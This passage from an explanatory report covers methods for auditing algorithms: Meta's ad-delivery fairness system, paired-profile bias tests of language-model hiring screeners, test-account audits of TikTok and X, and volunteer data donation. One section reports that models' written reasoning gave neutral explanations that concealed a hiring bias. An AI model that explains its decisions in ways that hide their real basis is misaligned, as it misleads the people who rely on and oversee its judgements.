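variance = ½ × (|eligible share − delivered share| for each group, added up)

If men and women each make up half of an ad's eligible audience but its views split 40 to 60, the variance is 10%. Meta then adjusts the bids to shift delivery. The settlement requires a variance of no more than 10% by gender for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and by race for 81% of them. Meta later extended the system voluntarily to job and credit ads.

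Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's discrimination mitigation system from outside with 36 paired campaigns. They ran each ad twice and labelled one copy as a housing ad, which switched the system on for that copy. Because Meta may reject a housing ad without that label, they used non-housing ads, including ads for golf, a hair product and two universities. They built balanced audiences from North Carolina voter records.

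Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The researchers did not know Meta's baseline and estimated it by averaging the ads that ran with the system on, so those ads were bound to look fairly close to it. But ads for very different products reached audiences with similar racial mixes, which is hard to explain unless the system works. The variance by gender changed less because it was already under 5% in 15 of the 18 gender tests.

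The job and credit labels had a much weaker effect than the housing label. An ad for the hair product reached an audience that was 60–65% Black with no label, 43–44% Black when labelled as housing, and 55–60% Black when labelled as a job or credit ad. This comparison used only one ad, repeated on three audiences, but it gives little reason to assume that the voluntary version works as well as the one the settlement requires.

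Across the 36 pairs, the system also reduced the number of people reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad. The settlement permits this because its formula is based on views rather than people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly equal.

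The settlement put Meta under court oversight through June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. A month after that date, Meta changed the defaults for housing, job and financial ads. New ads created through its programming interface now use Advantage+ Audience, its automated audience tool, by default (Farah and Jain, 2026, *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0*). Advertisers who restrict the audience must choose whether to use the tool. The change leaves more of the selection to Meta's software, which makes tests of delivery more important.

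Google's ad delivery can be skewed too. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses and wanted to reach men and women equally. From April to November 2024, Google's delivery consistently favoured users it had labelled male. The campaign was not a paired test, so it shows that a real advertiser had the problem but not what caused it. The researchers and the agency then reduced the skew by splitting the budget between campaigns targeted by Google's male and female labels, while still including users whose gender Google could not infer.

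### Language models that screen applicants

Employers now use language models to sort applications, and researchers have tested many of these models with invented candidates. In the largest such test, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles. The profiles in a pair differed only in the candidate's name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

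GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. It accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and seven of those results remained significant after a correction for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations, though they tested only one older model. They also say that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds the one among human employers, for which they use 1.6 points, but Kline and colleagues give 2.1 points as their main result, which is almost identical to the model's gap.

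The number of pairs with different answers shows how sensitive a model is to names, and a model can be highly sensitive without strongly favouring either group. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but most of those differences cancelled out. Such a model may also be sensitive to other changes. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that models that retrieve résumés can react as much to edits unrelated to demographics as to changes of race or gender. An auditor should therefore include control pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as a hobby.

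Results also depend on how much detail about the job the prompt includes. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias when they used simple prompts with instructions not to discriminate. When they added a company's name, a description of its culture and, in some tests, an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral explanations that did not reveal the bias.

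Vohra and Ravikiran are among the few to have tested lending. They sent 40,726 requests about job applications, consumer credit files and emergency patients to five recent models. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race and gender remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as one that an earlier study had found in charitable aid, but the lending results were not precise enough to do the same. They found no significant differences in loan approvals, but this is only modest reassurance because they used just 12 base credit files.

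Their study also shows how mismatched applications can distort the results. When the researchers reworded the instructions for part of the hiring test, Black candidates seemed to do 0.32 points worse on a five-point scale. But the two groups had received different applications in that part. Once the researchers compared like with like, the effect of the wording was about 0.01 points.

The result can also depend on which outcome the auditor records. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model's average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions, whereas most of the newer models Gao and colleagues tested favoured women for interviews. But the male versions in Keita and colleagues' study also used descriptions such as "decisive", while the female versions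 used ones such as "empathetic". In a smaller test, male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four when the descriptions were identical.

None of these studies tested a hiring product as an employer uses it, with the employer's own instructions, cut-off score and applicants. A company description can create a gap of several points, so finding no gap in the underlying model is weak evidence that the product has none.

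### When matched pairs mislead

In 1993, the economist James Heckman and the legal scholar Peter Siegelman objected that matched pairs can show discrimination where there is none, or hide it where it exists. Auditors match only the traits they can see. Suppose employers invite anyone whose overall suitability clears a bar, and suitability includes traits that the auditor hasn't matched. Even if these traits are equal on average in both groups, they may vary more in one. For a group whose unmatched traits have a spread of σ, the chance of an invitation is

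P = Φ((q − c) / σ)

where q is the quality shown on the résumé, c is the bar, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

A difference in the spread of unmatched traits could produce the whole gap in the example of 1,000 pairs. If the résumés fall short of the bar by 0.82 times group B's spread, 20.5% of B's applicants get an invitation. If group A's spread is 9% wider, 22.5% of A's applicants do, because more of them have unmatched traits good enough to make up the shortfall. If the résumés are instead the same distance above the bar, the gap reverses, to 77.5% for A and 79.5% for B, so its direction depends on how good the auditor's résumés are.

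Sending written applications instead of actors removes differences in manner between testers, but the spread of unobserved qualifications may still differ between the two groups. In 2012 the economist David Neumark proposed correcting for this statistically by sending résumés of varying quality. In his model, a better résumé has more effect on the group with the smaller spread, so the auditor can estimate the ratio of the spreads by comparing the effect of quality in the two groups. The auditor can then remove the part of the gap caused by the difference in spread. The method assumes that employers value the same improvement equally in both groups.

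Another reply is that people with equal résumés did get different answers, whatever the employer's reason. I find this convincing evidence of unequal treatment, but the objection still limits what the auditor can say about motive, or about applicants who are much stronger or weaker than the invented ones.

Software's only input is the application file, so hidden impressions of the applicant can't affect its decision. But a program can still treat the groups differently near its cut-off and alike elsewhere, so auditors of software should also vary the quality of the applications.

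### What a name signals besides race

The test measures the effect of a distinctively Black name, which can also suggest education, income and citizenship. If an employer rejects "Lakisha" because the name sounds working-class, the test will still record a racial gap. Applicants with that name are worse off whatever the employer's reason, but the result may not apply to Black applicants named Emily.

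Using many names helps keep any one name's associations from dominating. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names per group. They also added other signals of race, such as memberships and languages, but these bring associations of their own. When they checked 504 versions, four models almost always recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic ones as intended. The models identified the White ones only 8% of the time, mostly answering that they could not tell. Karvonen and Marks signalled race through colleges instead, comparing the historically Black Howard and Morehouse with Georgetown and Emory. Models responded to the colleges too, though a college also signals prestige.

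### Invented applicants and real ones

Like other active audits, a paired test cannot show how many real people a system has harmed. If a screening program has a true gap in invitation rates of two percentage points, the disadvantaged group loses about ten invitations when 500 of its members apply and about 1,000 when 50,000 apply, but the test result is the same in both cases.

Multiplying the gap in interview invitation rates by the number of real applicants gives a sound estimate of how many lost an invitation only if those applicants resemble the invented ones. Real applicants may be better qualified, apply to different companies or have less distinctive names, and each of these differences could change the gap. Some of those who lost an invitation would not have been hired anyway. Estimating the number harmed requires records of real applicants and the decisions made about them.

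## Test accounts on social media and video platforms

Auditing a personalised feed takes longer than testing a hiring program, because the auditor has to run several accounts for days or weeks and record what the platform recommends to each. This works well for finding out how a feed responds to behaviour, but less well for detecting small effects of age or gender.

### Building an account

The auditor starts with a persona, a description of the user the account will imitate. For their study of X, Morosini and colleagues wrote 14 personas. They drew age, gender, race, city and education mostly from US census figures, and gave each persona one of the political types that the Pew Research Center has identified in surveys. The personas in *The DSA's Blind Spot* were much simpler, each consisting of an age, a gender and one interest, such as beauty or gaming.

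The auditor then registers the accounts and decides what the platform can learn about each. Morosini and colleagues signalled age through the birth date, gender through the display name, and location through the IP address. The accounts' profile pictures showed subjects such as landscapes that revealed nothing about the user. X doesn't ask for a user's gender, so the gender test depends on X inferring it from the display name. If X doesn't use names this way, the test will find no effect even if X treats men and women differently.

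A new account has no history, so the auditor usually trains it. The accounts in *The DSA's Blind Spot* searched for terms such as "makeup", then watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos until they had watched 25 or considered 51. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, each account made two searches on the first day, either expressing distress ("I feel depressed and lonely") or seeking help ("depression help"), and watched seven results from each search.

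After that, the accounts scroll through their feeds while software saves everything that appears, including what they skip. Accounts that will be compared run at the same time. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) ran three accounts for each combination of four stated ages (13, 16, 19 and 40) and three countries (France, Italy and Sweden). At first, those accounts only scrolled. Months later, they also searched for words linked to harm.

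| Study | Platform | Accounts | Duration | Posts or videos recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morosini and colleagues | X | 826 | 13 days on average | More than 200,000 |
| *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* | TikTok | 30 | 7 days | 8,727 |
| *The DSA's Blind Spot* | TikTok | 6 in the analysis | 10 days | 7,095 |
| Saffari and Pierri | TikTok | 36 | Two periods of 5 days per country | 36,971 |

### Twin accounts

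Two accounts with the same persona and behaviour still get different videos, because recommendation involves some randomness and small early differences can grow. An auditor who compares one "13-year-old" account with one "18-year-old" account could mistake this variation for an effect of age. Auditors can guard against this by running several identical accounts in each age group and checking whether the videos differ more between groups than within them.

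Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, developed a way to make more closely matched test accounts on TikTok's mobile app. They recorded the data that an account sent to TikTok as it watched and skipped videos, then sent the same data from new accounts. This gave the new accounts the original's viewing history, although they had not watched any videos. To check the method, the researchers cloned an account that had watched cooking videos. The four clones got about the same share of cooking videos as the original, and a far larger share than three accounts with no history.

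The researchers then made cloned accounts behave differently. In an initial test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". They repeated the comparison 15 times, with cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not interested" worked better than skipping in ten runs, and there was no clear difference in the other five, so an auditor who ran the experiment only once could have reported either result.

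Counting videos instead of accounts can make a study look more certain than it is, because videos in the same feed tend to resemble each other. If each account records m videos, and ρ is the correlation between two videos from the same account, then n videos carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With five accounts, 200 videos each and a ρ of 0.05, the 1,000 videos provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. The correction can also be small. When Saffari and Pierri allowed for differences between accounts in their search experiment, most of their margins of error barely changed, but they had only three accounts per group, which is very few for estimating such differences.

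The number of accounts needed depends on the size of the effect. If results for identical accounts have a standard deviation of σ, then to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of δ at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs roughly this many accounts in each group:

16σ² / δ²

If σ, the standard deviation within each group, is 10 percentage points, four accounts per group are enough to detect a gap of 20 points, but detecting a gap of 5 points requires 64 per group and a gap of one point requires 1,600. Small studies can therefore show that a feed responds strongly to behaviour, but they can rarely establish whether it responds to a stated age or gender.

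### Scripts and AI agents

Many test accounts follow fixed rules, such as watching any video with a certain hashtag. Newer studies use language models to make the accounts less mechanical. Morosini and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the account's persona and the text of each post, and let it choose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, a language model only classified whether a video was about mental health, and a rule then set how long the account watched.

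The AI agents on X still behaved strangely. They opened the replies to 57% of posts, liked 6%, and followed only 13 authors in 243,259 decisions. The model made each decision with no memory of the previous ones. Morosini and colleagues argue that, to be compared, twins need only behave like each other, not like people. This is true of the comparison, but X may respond differently to a more typical user.

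Timing matters most on TikTok because the app relies heavily on how long people watch. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, the model typically took about five seconds to classify a video, so every video got about seven seconds of viewing, even on accounts meant to avoid the topic. An uninterested teenager can swipe much faster. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts skipped videos after 0.2 to 2 seconds, and Saffari and Pierri's scrolled on after half a second to a second. A "passive" account in one study may therefore signal more interest than one in another.

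In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, viewing behaviour had a large effect on which videos test accounts were shown. Mental-health videos made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that watched them for an extra 25 seconds, 16–20% for accounts that gave every video the same six to eight seconds, and 11–13% for accounts that skipped them. The wording of the first search made little difference to these shares. Among the accounts that watched these videos for longer, those that had searched for help got more supportive videos, but they still got potentially harmful ones.

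### Labelling errors

Language models usually do the labelling too, because tens of thousands of videos are too many for people to watch. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, one person checked the model's labels on 100 videos. The model had flagged every video about mental health among them, but only 63% of the videos it flagged were about mental health, partly because its instructions were to include doubtful cases.

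The model flagged about a quarter of all the videos in the study. If 37% of those flags were wrong, it mislabelled about 11% of the unrelated videos, which is nearly as large as the share of related videos that the avoiding accounts appeared to see. Correcting for these errors would still leave a gap between the watching and avoiding accounts, but the results might no longer support the claim that avoiding the videos never quite removes them from the feed.

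The study also reports that at least 98.5% of sessions included a potentially harmful video among the first 40. A model that wrongly flagged one harmless video in ten would produce that figure even if no video were harmful, since 1 − 0.9⁴⁰ is 98.5%.

Saffari and Pierri checked their labels more thoroughly, against the judgements of native speakers on 300 videos. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

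κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The best of ten combinations of model and input, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash using eight still frames from each video along with its text, scored 0.42. When the model was given the whole video instead, its estimates of harmful content rose by 3 to 12 percentage points, so differences of a few points between countries or ages in this study mean little.

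### Age, gender and location

The study of X had by far the most accounts of the studies that tested whether a platform responds to who users appear to be. Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 accounts, the number in their abstract, but some failed verification at sign-up and only 826 ran. In November 2024, just after the US presidential election, they used the accounts to compare two feeds: "For You", which X's algorithm selects, and "Following", which shows posts from followed accounts in order of time. For each type of content, they measured its share of "For You" minus its share of "Following".

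Averaged over all personas, changing the apparent age, gender or location had little effect. Two of the 18 estimates were statistically significant. An older age raised the outcome for toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered the outcome for polarising posts by 1.6 points. Neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

Effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out. When Morosini and colleagues analysed each persona separately, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. Tests of all the estimates together also pointed to some response for each of the six types of content. But with about 15 accounts in each group, no single estimate is dependable, and they call this analysis exploratory.

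The two feeds themselves differed more clearly. Toxic posts were 39% more common in "For You", a rise of only about 1.5 percentage points from 3.9%. Political posts were 14% more common, a rise of more than five points from 38%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because "For You" also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

*The DSA's Blind Spot* tests whether TikTok targets advertising at minors according to their interests, which the EU's Digital Services Act forbids. For each interest, the researchers ran an account with a stated age of 16 or 17 alongside one with a stated age of 20 or 21. They separated formal ads, which TikTok is paid to show, from promotion by brands and influencers, which falls outside the Act's definition of advertising. They measured targeting as the share of an account's ads that matched its interest, minus the share of ads on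 the same topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests.

For promotion by brands and influencers, this difference was 84 to 93 percentage points for minors and 60 to 87 for adults. Each combination of age and interest had only one account, but gaps this large in all six accounts are unlikely to be due to chance. An ordinary explanation is that an account that watches, likes and bookmarks beauty videos gets more of them, and many promote products. Minors still see commercial content matched to their interests, which is the paper's legal point, but the result doesn't show that anyone singled them out because of their age.

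The finding that TikTok complies with the ban on profiling minors for formal ads is weaker, because the three minor accounts saw only 28 formal ads between them, too few to rule out profiling. The adult accounts saw 515, which suggests that TikTok shows minors fewer formal ads, although in the beauty pair the minor saw more. On the minor's gaming account, three of the seven formal ads were about gaming. This gives a difference of 33 points, larger than for any adult account, but three ads are not good evidence of profiling.

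In Saffari and Pierri's study, stating a younger age did not consistently protect accounts from harmful videos. When accounts only scrolled, the model labelled 24–28% of the videos shown to 13-year-olds as harmful. The share for 19-year-olds was higher in Sweden (38%) and Italy (49%), but in France it was about the same at every age. "Harmful" included sexually suggestive videos and other content that TikTok allows for adults but restricts for minors. In Italy and Sweden, 13-year-olds saw less of this restricted content than 40-year-olds did, as they should under TikTok's age limits. Content that TikTok bans for everyone was no less common in minors' feeds than in adults'.

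### What a platform can be made to show

Saffari and Pierri's accounts also searched for 21 terms, including the local words for "casino", "alcohol" and "sex". Between 35% and 56% of the results were harmful by the study's definition, which is unsurprising given the search terms. Accounts registered as 13-year-olds got nearly as much age-restricted content as adult accounts did, with no visible warning or block, which is more telling. After the searches, the feeds soon returned to roughly their earlier levels of harmful content.

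Saffari and Pierri describe their findings as "upper-bound claims about what the algorithm can serve" to accounts with simple behaviour, not as estimates of what real users see. But "upper bound" is misleading, because an account that behaved differently might see more harm. The study also probably undercounts the most explicit content, because Google's safety filter blocked the labelling of about 1% of the videos, and nudity was the most affected category.

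An auditor who wants the worst case has to search for it. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, built a program that learns by trial and error which actions steer a TikTok feed towards a chosen topic and mood. After each action, the program scores the next video on two scales from 0 to 1, one for topic and one for sentiment. If d is the distance from that video to the target, the program receives this reward:

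reward = 1 − d / √2

A program that learns to prefer actions that earn higher rewards got TikTok to serve it twice as much negative mental-health content as a control account received. Few people would use the app this way, so the result shows what the feed can serve rather than what it usually serves.

Small studies by campaign groups are also best read as evidence of what can happen. *The Looks Trap* (December 2026), a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, used six test accounts. If a harm reached half of all accounts following a given script, the chance that none of six accounts would encounter it is less than 2%. If it reached one in ten, that chance is 53%. Even if all six encountered the harm, the true share of accounts following that script that would encounter it could be as low as about 61%.

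### Testing moderation

Auditors can also test how a platform responds to complaints. In a 2026 study, researchers at the University of Bath reported 455 drug-selling accounts to TikTok, and TikTok answered "no violation" to 95.2% of the reports.

This measures how TikTok responds to reports, not how common drug dealing is, because the researchers chose which accounts to report. It suggests that TikTok seldom removes accounts of this kind when someone reports them. An auditor could learn more by also reporting some harmless accounts. If TikTok gave nearly all of them the same answer, its reviewers would barely be distinguishing drug sellers from other users.

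### How design choices change the result

Chandio, Pirwani Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, compared ways of auditing YouTube, such as with and without logging in. They found that some choices change the recommendations an auditor collects, while for others auditors can use fewer resources without losing accuracy. Auditors also have to choose whether test accounts should click on every suggested video. Real viewers don't do this, so the choice matters in the dispute over whether YouTube radicalises people.

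An auditor of a real platform can't easily check whether a result is correct. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) therefore simulated Twitter. They trained a model to predict likes and retweets, using 16.7 million tweet views recorded by volunteers' browsers. They then used the model to rank tweets for 6,363 simulated users and compared these feeds with chronological ones.

Ranking changed the feed more when users followed more accounts, because the algorithm had more tweets to choose from. For users who followed between 10 and 100 accounts, the typical tweet in the ranked feed was about two hours older than in the chronological feed. With realistic numbers of followed accounts, the gap was 3.7 hours. Three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, so test accounts that follow only a few dozen may understate the effect of ranking.

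Short sessions can overstate how much ranking reduces the diversity of authors. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked only at the first ten tweets, the reduction was 40%, compared with 30% for sessions of realistic length.

The choice of measure can reverse a finding. With ranking, 9.7% fewer far-left users saw at least one tweet from members of parliament for LFI, a far-left French party, than without it. But far-left users as a group saw these tweets 34.4% more times. Ranking showed the tweets to fewer people, but more often, so an auditor could report either suppression or amplification.

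The results also depend on whether users are analysed together or by political group. Across all simulated users, ranking favoured right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones. Within each political group, it mostly favoured politicians who shared the group's views, although far-left users also saw more of some far-right politicians who were similarly hostile to elites. A system that only predicts what each user will like can therefore produce an overall advantage for the right.

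X itself may work differently from the simulation. In Morosini and colleagues' study, right-leaning posts were 22% more common in "For You" for left-leaning personas and 25% more common for right-leaning ones. Left-leaning posts were 17% less common for right-leaning personas and about as common for left-leaning ones. The simulation is better evidence about audit methods than about X because it leaves out much of the real system, including recommendations from accounts a user doesn't follow and the way a feed adapts to past behaviour.

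### Bans, locations and new accounts

Platforms try to keep out automated accounts, mainly to stop spam and fraud, so auditors have to make theirs look human. This often breaks a platform's terms of use, which can raise questions of contract and computer-crime law. Morosini and colleagues spread out the creation of their accounts, varied their session times and added human-like pauses. X still locked some of the accounts until the researchers confirmed an email address. Kaplan and colleagues had to solve some sign-up puzzles by hand. It is harder when a platform requires a phone number, since the auditor may need a separate one for each account.

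Losing accounts can bias a comparison if one group loses more than another. On X, 219 of the 280 planned baseline accounts got through sign-up, but only 191 of the 280 with a changed location did. Morosini and colleagues argue that these losses reduce precision without causing bias, because accounts in the same group are interchangeable. That is reasonable as long as X would have treated the rejected accounts like the ones that got through. Once running, accounts in each group lasted about equally long.

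Faking a location adds uncertainty to an audit. TikTok chooses videos partly by the country of the internet connection, so Saffari and Pierri used a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from elsewhere. They didn't measure whether TikTok treats VPN traffic differently. Morosini and colleagues paid for connections through home internet addresses, which are harder to detect. Many TikTok audits use the website, although about two-thirds of the service's traffic comes from mobile devices. To study the app, Kaplan and colleagues had to get past its encryption and work out how it reports viewing to TikTok.

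Labelling videos has become cheap. Saffari and Pierri paid about $50 to have Gemini label a sample of roughly 6,000 videos in two ways. Running the accounts costs more because it requires computers that can analyse videos as they play and people to watch for problems. *The DSA's Blind Spot* cites these demands as a reason for limiting the study to one country, four topics and ten days.

Such short studies can measure a feed before its recommendations have stabilized. On their first day, accounts on X saw 22% fewer left-leaning posts in "For You" than in "Following", a statistically significant gap. Over the whole first week, the gap was 6% and not statistically significant. An auditor who had stopped after a day would have reported that X suppresses left-leaning posts. The estimates barely changed after the first week, but they may not hold for an account with years of likes and follows.

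## Watching real use through volunteers, platform data and decision records

Passive monitoring can show what long-time users encounter, but researchers depend on volunteers, companies or public bodies for the data, and each source leaves out different people and harms.

| Source | What it records | Who or what is missing | Harms it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Posts as a website displays them | Phone apps; people who won't install it | Harmful or skewed feeds |
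| Exported personal data | An account's own history, often over months | People who don't complete the donation; deleted posts | How often people encounter harmful content |
| Commercial browsing panel | Addresses of web pages visited, with times | Most activity inside apps; people who refuse tracking | Visits to harmful sites and the routes to them |
| Research API | Public posts and their view counts | Who saw each post; deleted or excluded posts | The spread of harmful posts |
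| Transparency database | Moderation decisions that platforms report | The posts themselves; everything the platform left up | Late or unexplained moderation |
| Decision records | Scores or decisions joined to later outcomes | People the system never scored; unrecorded outcomes | Errors that fall more heavily on one group |

### Browser extensions

A browser extension is a small program that a volunteer adds to a web browser. It can save each post when the site displays it, including posts the volunteer scrolls past and posts the author later deletes. But extensions don't work inside phone apps, and many people who install one contribute no data. Horus, which supplied the data for *Auditing the audits*, had 2,258 installations but only 739 active Twitter users.

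Researchers can also collect a feed that the user would not otherwise have seen. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* uses data that another team collected from 806 Americans in February 2023, saving each person's algorithmic and chronological Twitter feeds at the same time. The paper compares each person's two feeds, so differences between people cannot explain differences between the feeds.

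More than three-quarters of the participants leaned left, so the researchers matched each right-leaning participant with a similar left-leaning one, for a sample of 376 people. Posts from Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of them and the algorithmic feeds of 179. Right-leaning accounts in general also reached more people in the algorithmic feed. This advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for posting style, verification and attention from Musk. Those factors may explain the advantage, but people reading the algorithmic feed still saw more of the right-leaning accounts.

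### Exported personal data

Platforms create export files to answer users' requests for their data, not to help researchers. The contents differ between platforms and change over time, as Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*. TikTok's viewing history, for example, identifies each video only by its web address and does not record how long the user watched.

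*Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (Yang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) examines compulsive use of TikTok. The researchers had to infer viewing time from the gap before the next video, and they treated most gaps of more than 181 seconds as breaks. The files covered only the previous 180 days, and the researchers could retrieve details for 88% of the videos. The rest had been deleted or made private, which matters for a study of harm if harmful videos disappear more often than others.

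Exports are well suited to measuring prevalence when the donors come from a random sample. In *Online Sports Betting Hits Social Feeds*, Barari, Kresovich and Emery (2026) invited members of a US survey panel to donate data from Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. Of 2,557 eligible people, 831 agreed and 363 (14%) completed the process. About 36% of the donors had seen gambling content in the previous week, and 10% of all donors, about 36 people, saw about half of it. With so few people seeing so much of the content, a few missing donors could change the average a lot.

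Gambling content reached 49% of TikTok users and 20% of Instagram users in the study, but the two figures are hard to compare. NORC, the research organisation that ran it, searched the text of TikTok videos but only the names of Instagram accounts. A betting clip from an account whose name didn't suggest gambling would count on TikTok but not on Instagram.

Donated data can also show differences between groups. In another project, NORC found that Black, Latino, lower-income and rural respondents saw disproportionately more food and drink advertising.

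Long viewing histories let researchers follow what happens after a user watches a video. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) reports a Washington Post analysis of 14.8 million videos shown to nearly 900 US users. For each mental-health video, the Post counted how many of the previous 50 videos and how many of the next 50 were on the same topic. It then averaged the change separately for videos users watched almost to the end and videos they skipped.

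Undoing the effect of one full viewing took 2.2 skips for mental health videos, compared with 1.3 for videos about cats or politics. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how its recommendations work. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'*, the histories also came from readers who chose to submit them. People who felt trapped by their feeds may have been especially keen to take part.

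### When volunteers differ from other users

Suppose that heavy users make up 10% of a platform's users, and that 8% of the videos they see are harmful. For everyone else, the figure is 1%. The average across all users is

0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.7%

If heavy users make up 30% of the volunteers in a study, the average among volunteers is

0.30 × 8% + 0.70 × 1% = 3.1%

This is nearly twice the true figure, and recruiting more volunteers of the same kind would not help. The researcher can correct the estimate by reweighting, which means giving each volunteer a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each heavy user gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33, and everyone else gets 0.90 / 0.70, or about 1.29. The weighted average is correct:

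0.33 × 0.30 × 8% + 1.29 × 0.70 × 1% ≈ 1.7%

Reweighting works only if the volunteers in each group see about as much harm as the non-volunteers in that group. Suppose heavy users with the worst feeds are ashamed of them and don't volunteer, so the average among heavy users who do is 5% instead of 8%. The weighted estimate is then 1.4% instead of the correct 1.7%. If instead the lighter users who volunteer do so because something upset them, and their average is 2% instead of 1%, the estimate is 2.6%. The second error is larger, even though the group average is off by less, because lighter users are 90% of the population.

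The researcher also needs to know the true share of heavy users. Someone who believed it was 20% would get an estimate of 2.4%. If a group has no volunteers, weighting cannot correct for its absence.

The study of compulsive TikTok use shows this bias. Yang and colleagues classed 436 of the 1,590 people they surveyed (27%) as "highly likely addicted", compared with 39 of the 107 donors (36%). This may be partly because the researchers accepted only histories with at least 90 days of activity, which excludes many light users. The highly likely addicted donors watched for an average of 87 minutes a day, compared with 62 for the middle group and 50 for the least addicted.

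The unweighted average for all donors is about 67 minutes a day. Reweighting the three groups to match the survey lowers it to about 64, so the imbalance matters little for viewing time. It would matter more for a harm concentrated among the heaviest users. The survey participants were also paid members of an online research site, and the weights don't make the sample representative of TikTok users in general.

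Researchers usually weight by age, gender and education because official statistics cover them. NORC also used region and race in weighting its survey. Such weighting corrects for a shortage of older donors, but not for a shortage of gamblers unless gambling is closely correlated with these variables.

A Dutch study that Ernesto de León presented at a June 2026 conference gives some reassurance about using data donors. The researchers invited about 4,600 members of a representative sample to donate data, and 500 did. *How Representative Are Data Donations?* (Bruns, 2026) reports that the donors were older, better educated, more skilled with technology and more trusting of science. But the relationships between traits and online behaviour were often similar among donors and in the full sample, although some changed direction. This supports using donors to study whether, for example, education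 is associated with reading news online. It gives much weaker support for using them to estimate prevalence, because a sample can reflect a relationship accurately and still produce the wrong average.

Many people who are willing to donate their data drop out because the process is a chore. *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?* (Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024) found that, among more than 900 German Facebook users, about 80% were willing to donate but only about a third of those managed to. *Data donation in the LISS panel* (Mulder, 2026) identifies the number of steps as the main barrier in a Dutch panel. *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) reports that participants also drop out when asked for a longer history, largely because platforms take longer to deliver the file.

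Some studies let donors delete entries before submitting them. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* examines this practice. Deleting entries protects donors' privacy, but they may remove the videos that a study of harm needs.

### Commercial browsing panels

Market-research companies pay people to install software that records the web pages they visit. Researchers can buy access to these records and often survey the same people. The data arrive continuously, unlike a donated file, and the participants joined for the money rather than out of worry about a particular platform. But people who accept constant tracking may differ from those who refuse. The software also usually records a page's address rather than everything on the page, and there may be no address to record when someone scrolls through a feed inside an app.

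Panels are most useful when the harm lies in visiting particular sites. Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, combined a survey of 1,151 American adults with their browsing records. They estimated that 26.2% of Americans visited at least one untrustworthy news site around the election, down from 44.3% in a similar study of 2016. Fewer people may have encountered false stories in 2020, or more may have encountered them in places a list of websites doesn't cover, such as a Facebook post or a video.

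The order in which people visit pages also gives some evidence of how they got to each one. Researchers have used it to study whether people reach extreme YouTube videos through recommendations or through links and subscriptions. But a panel that records only visits cannot show which recommendations people saw and ignored.

### Research APIs

A typical research API lets researchers search public posts and see counts of views and comments. They can use it to trace how a false story spread or to estimate how many views a set of harmful videos received. It does not show whose feeds the videos appeared in, so a million views could come from a million people or from far fewer people watching repeatedly.

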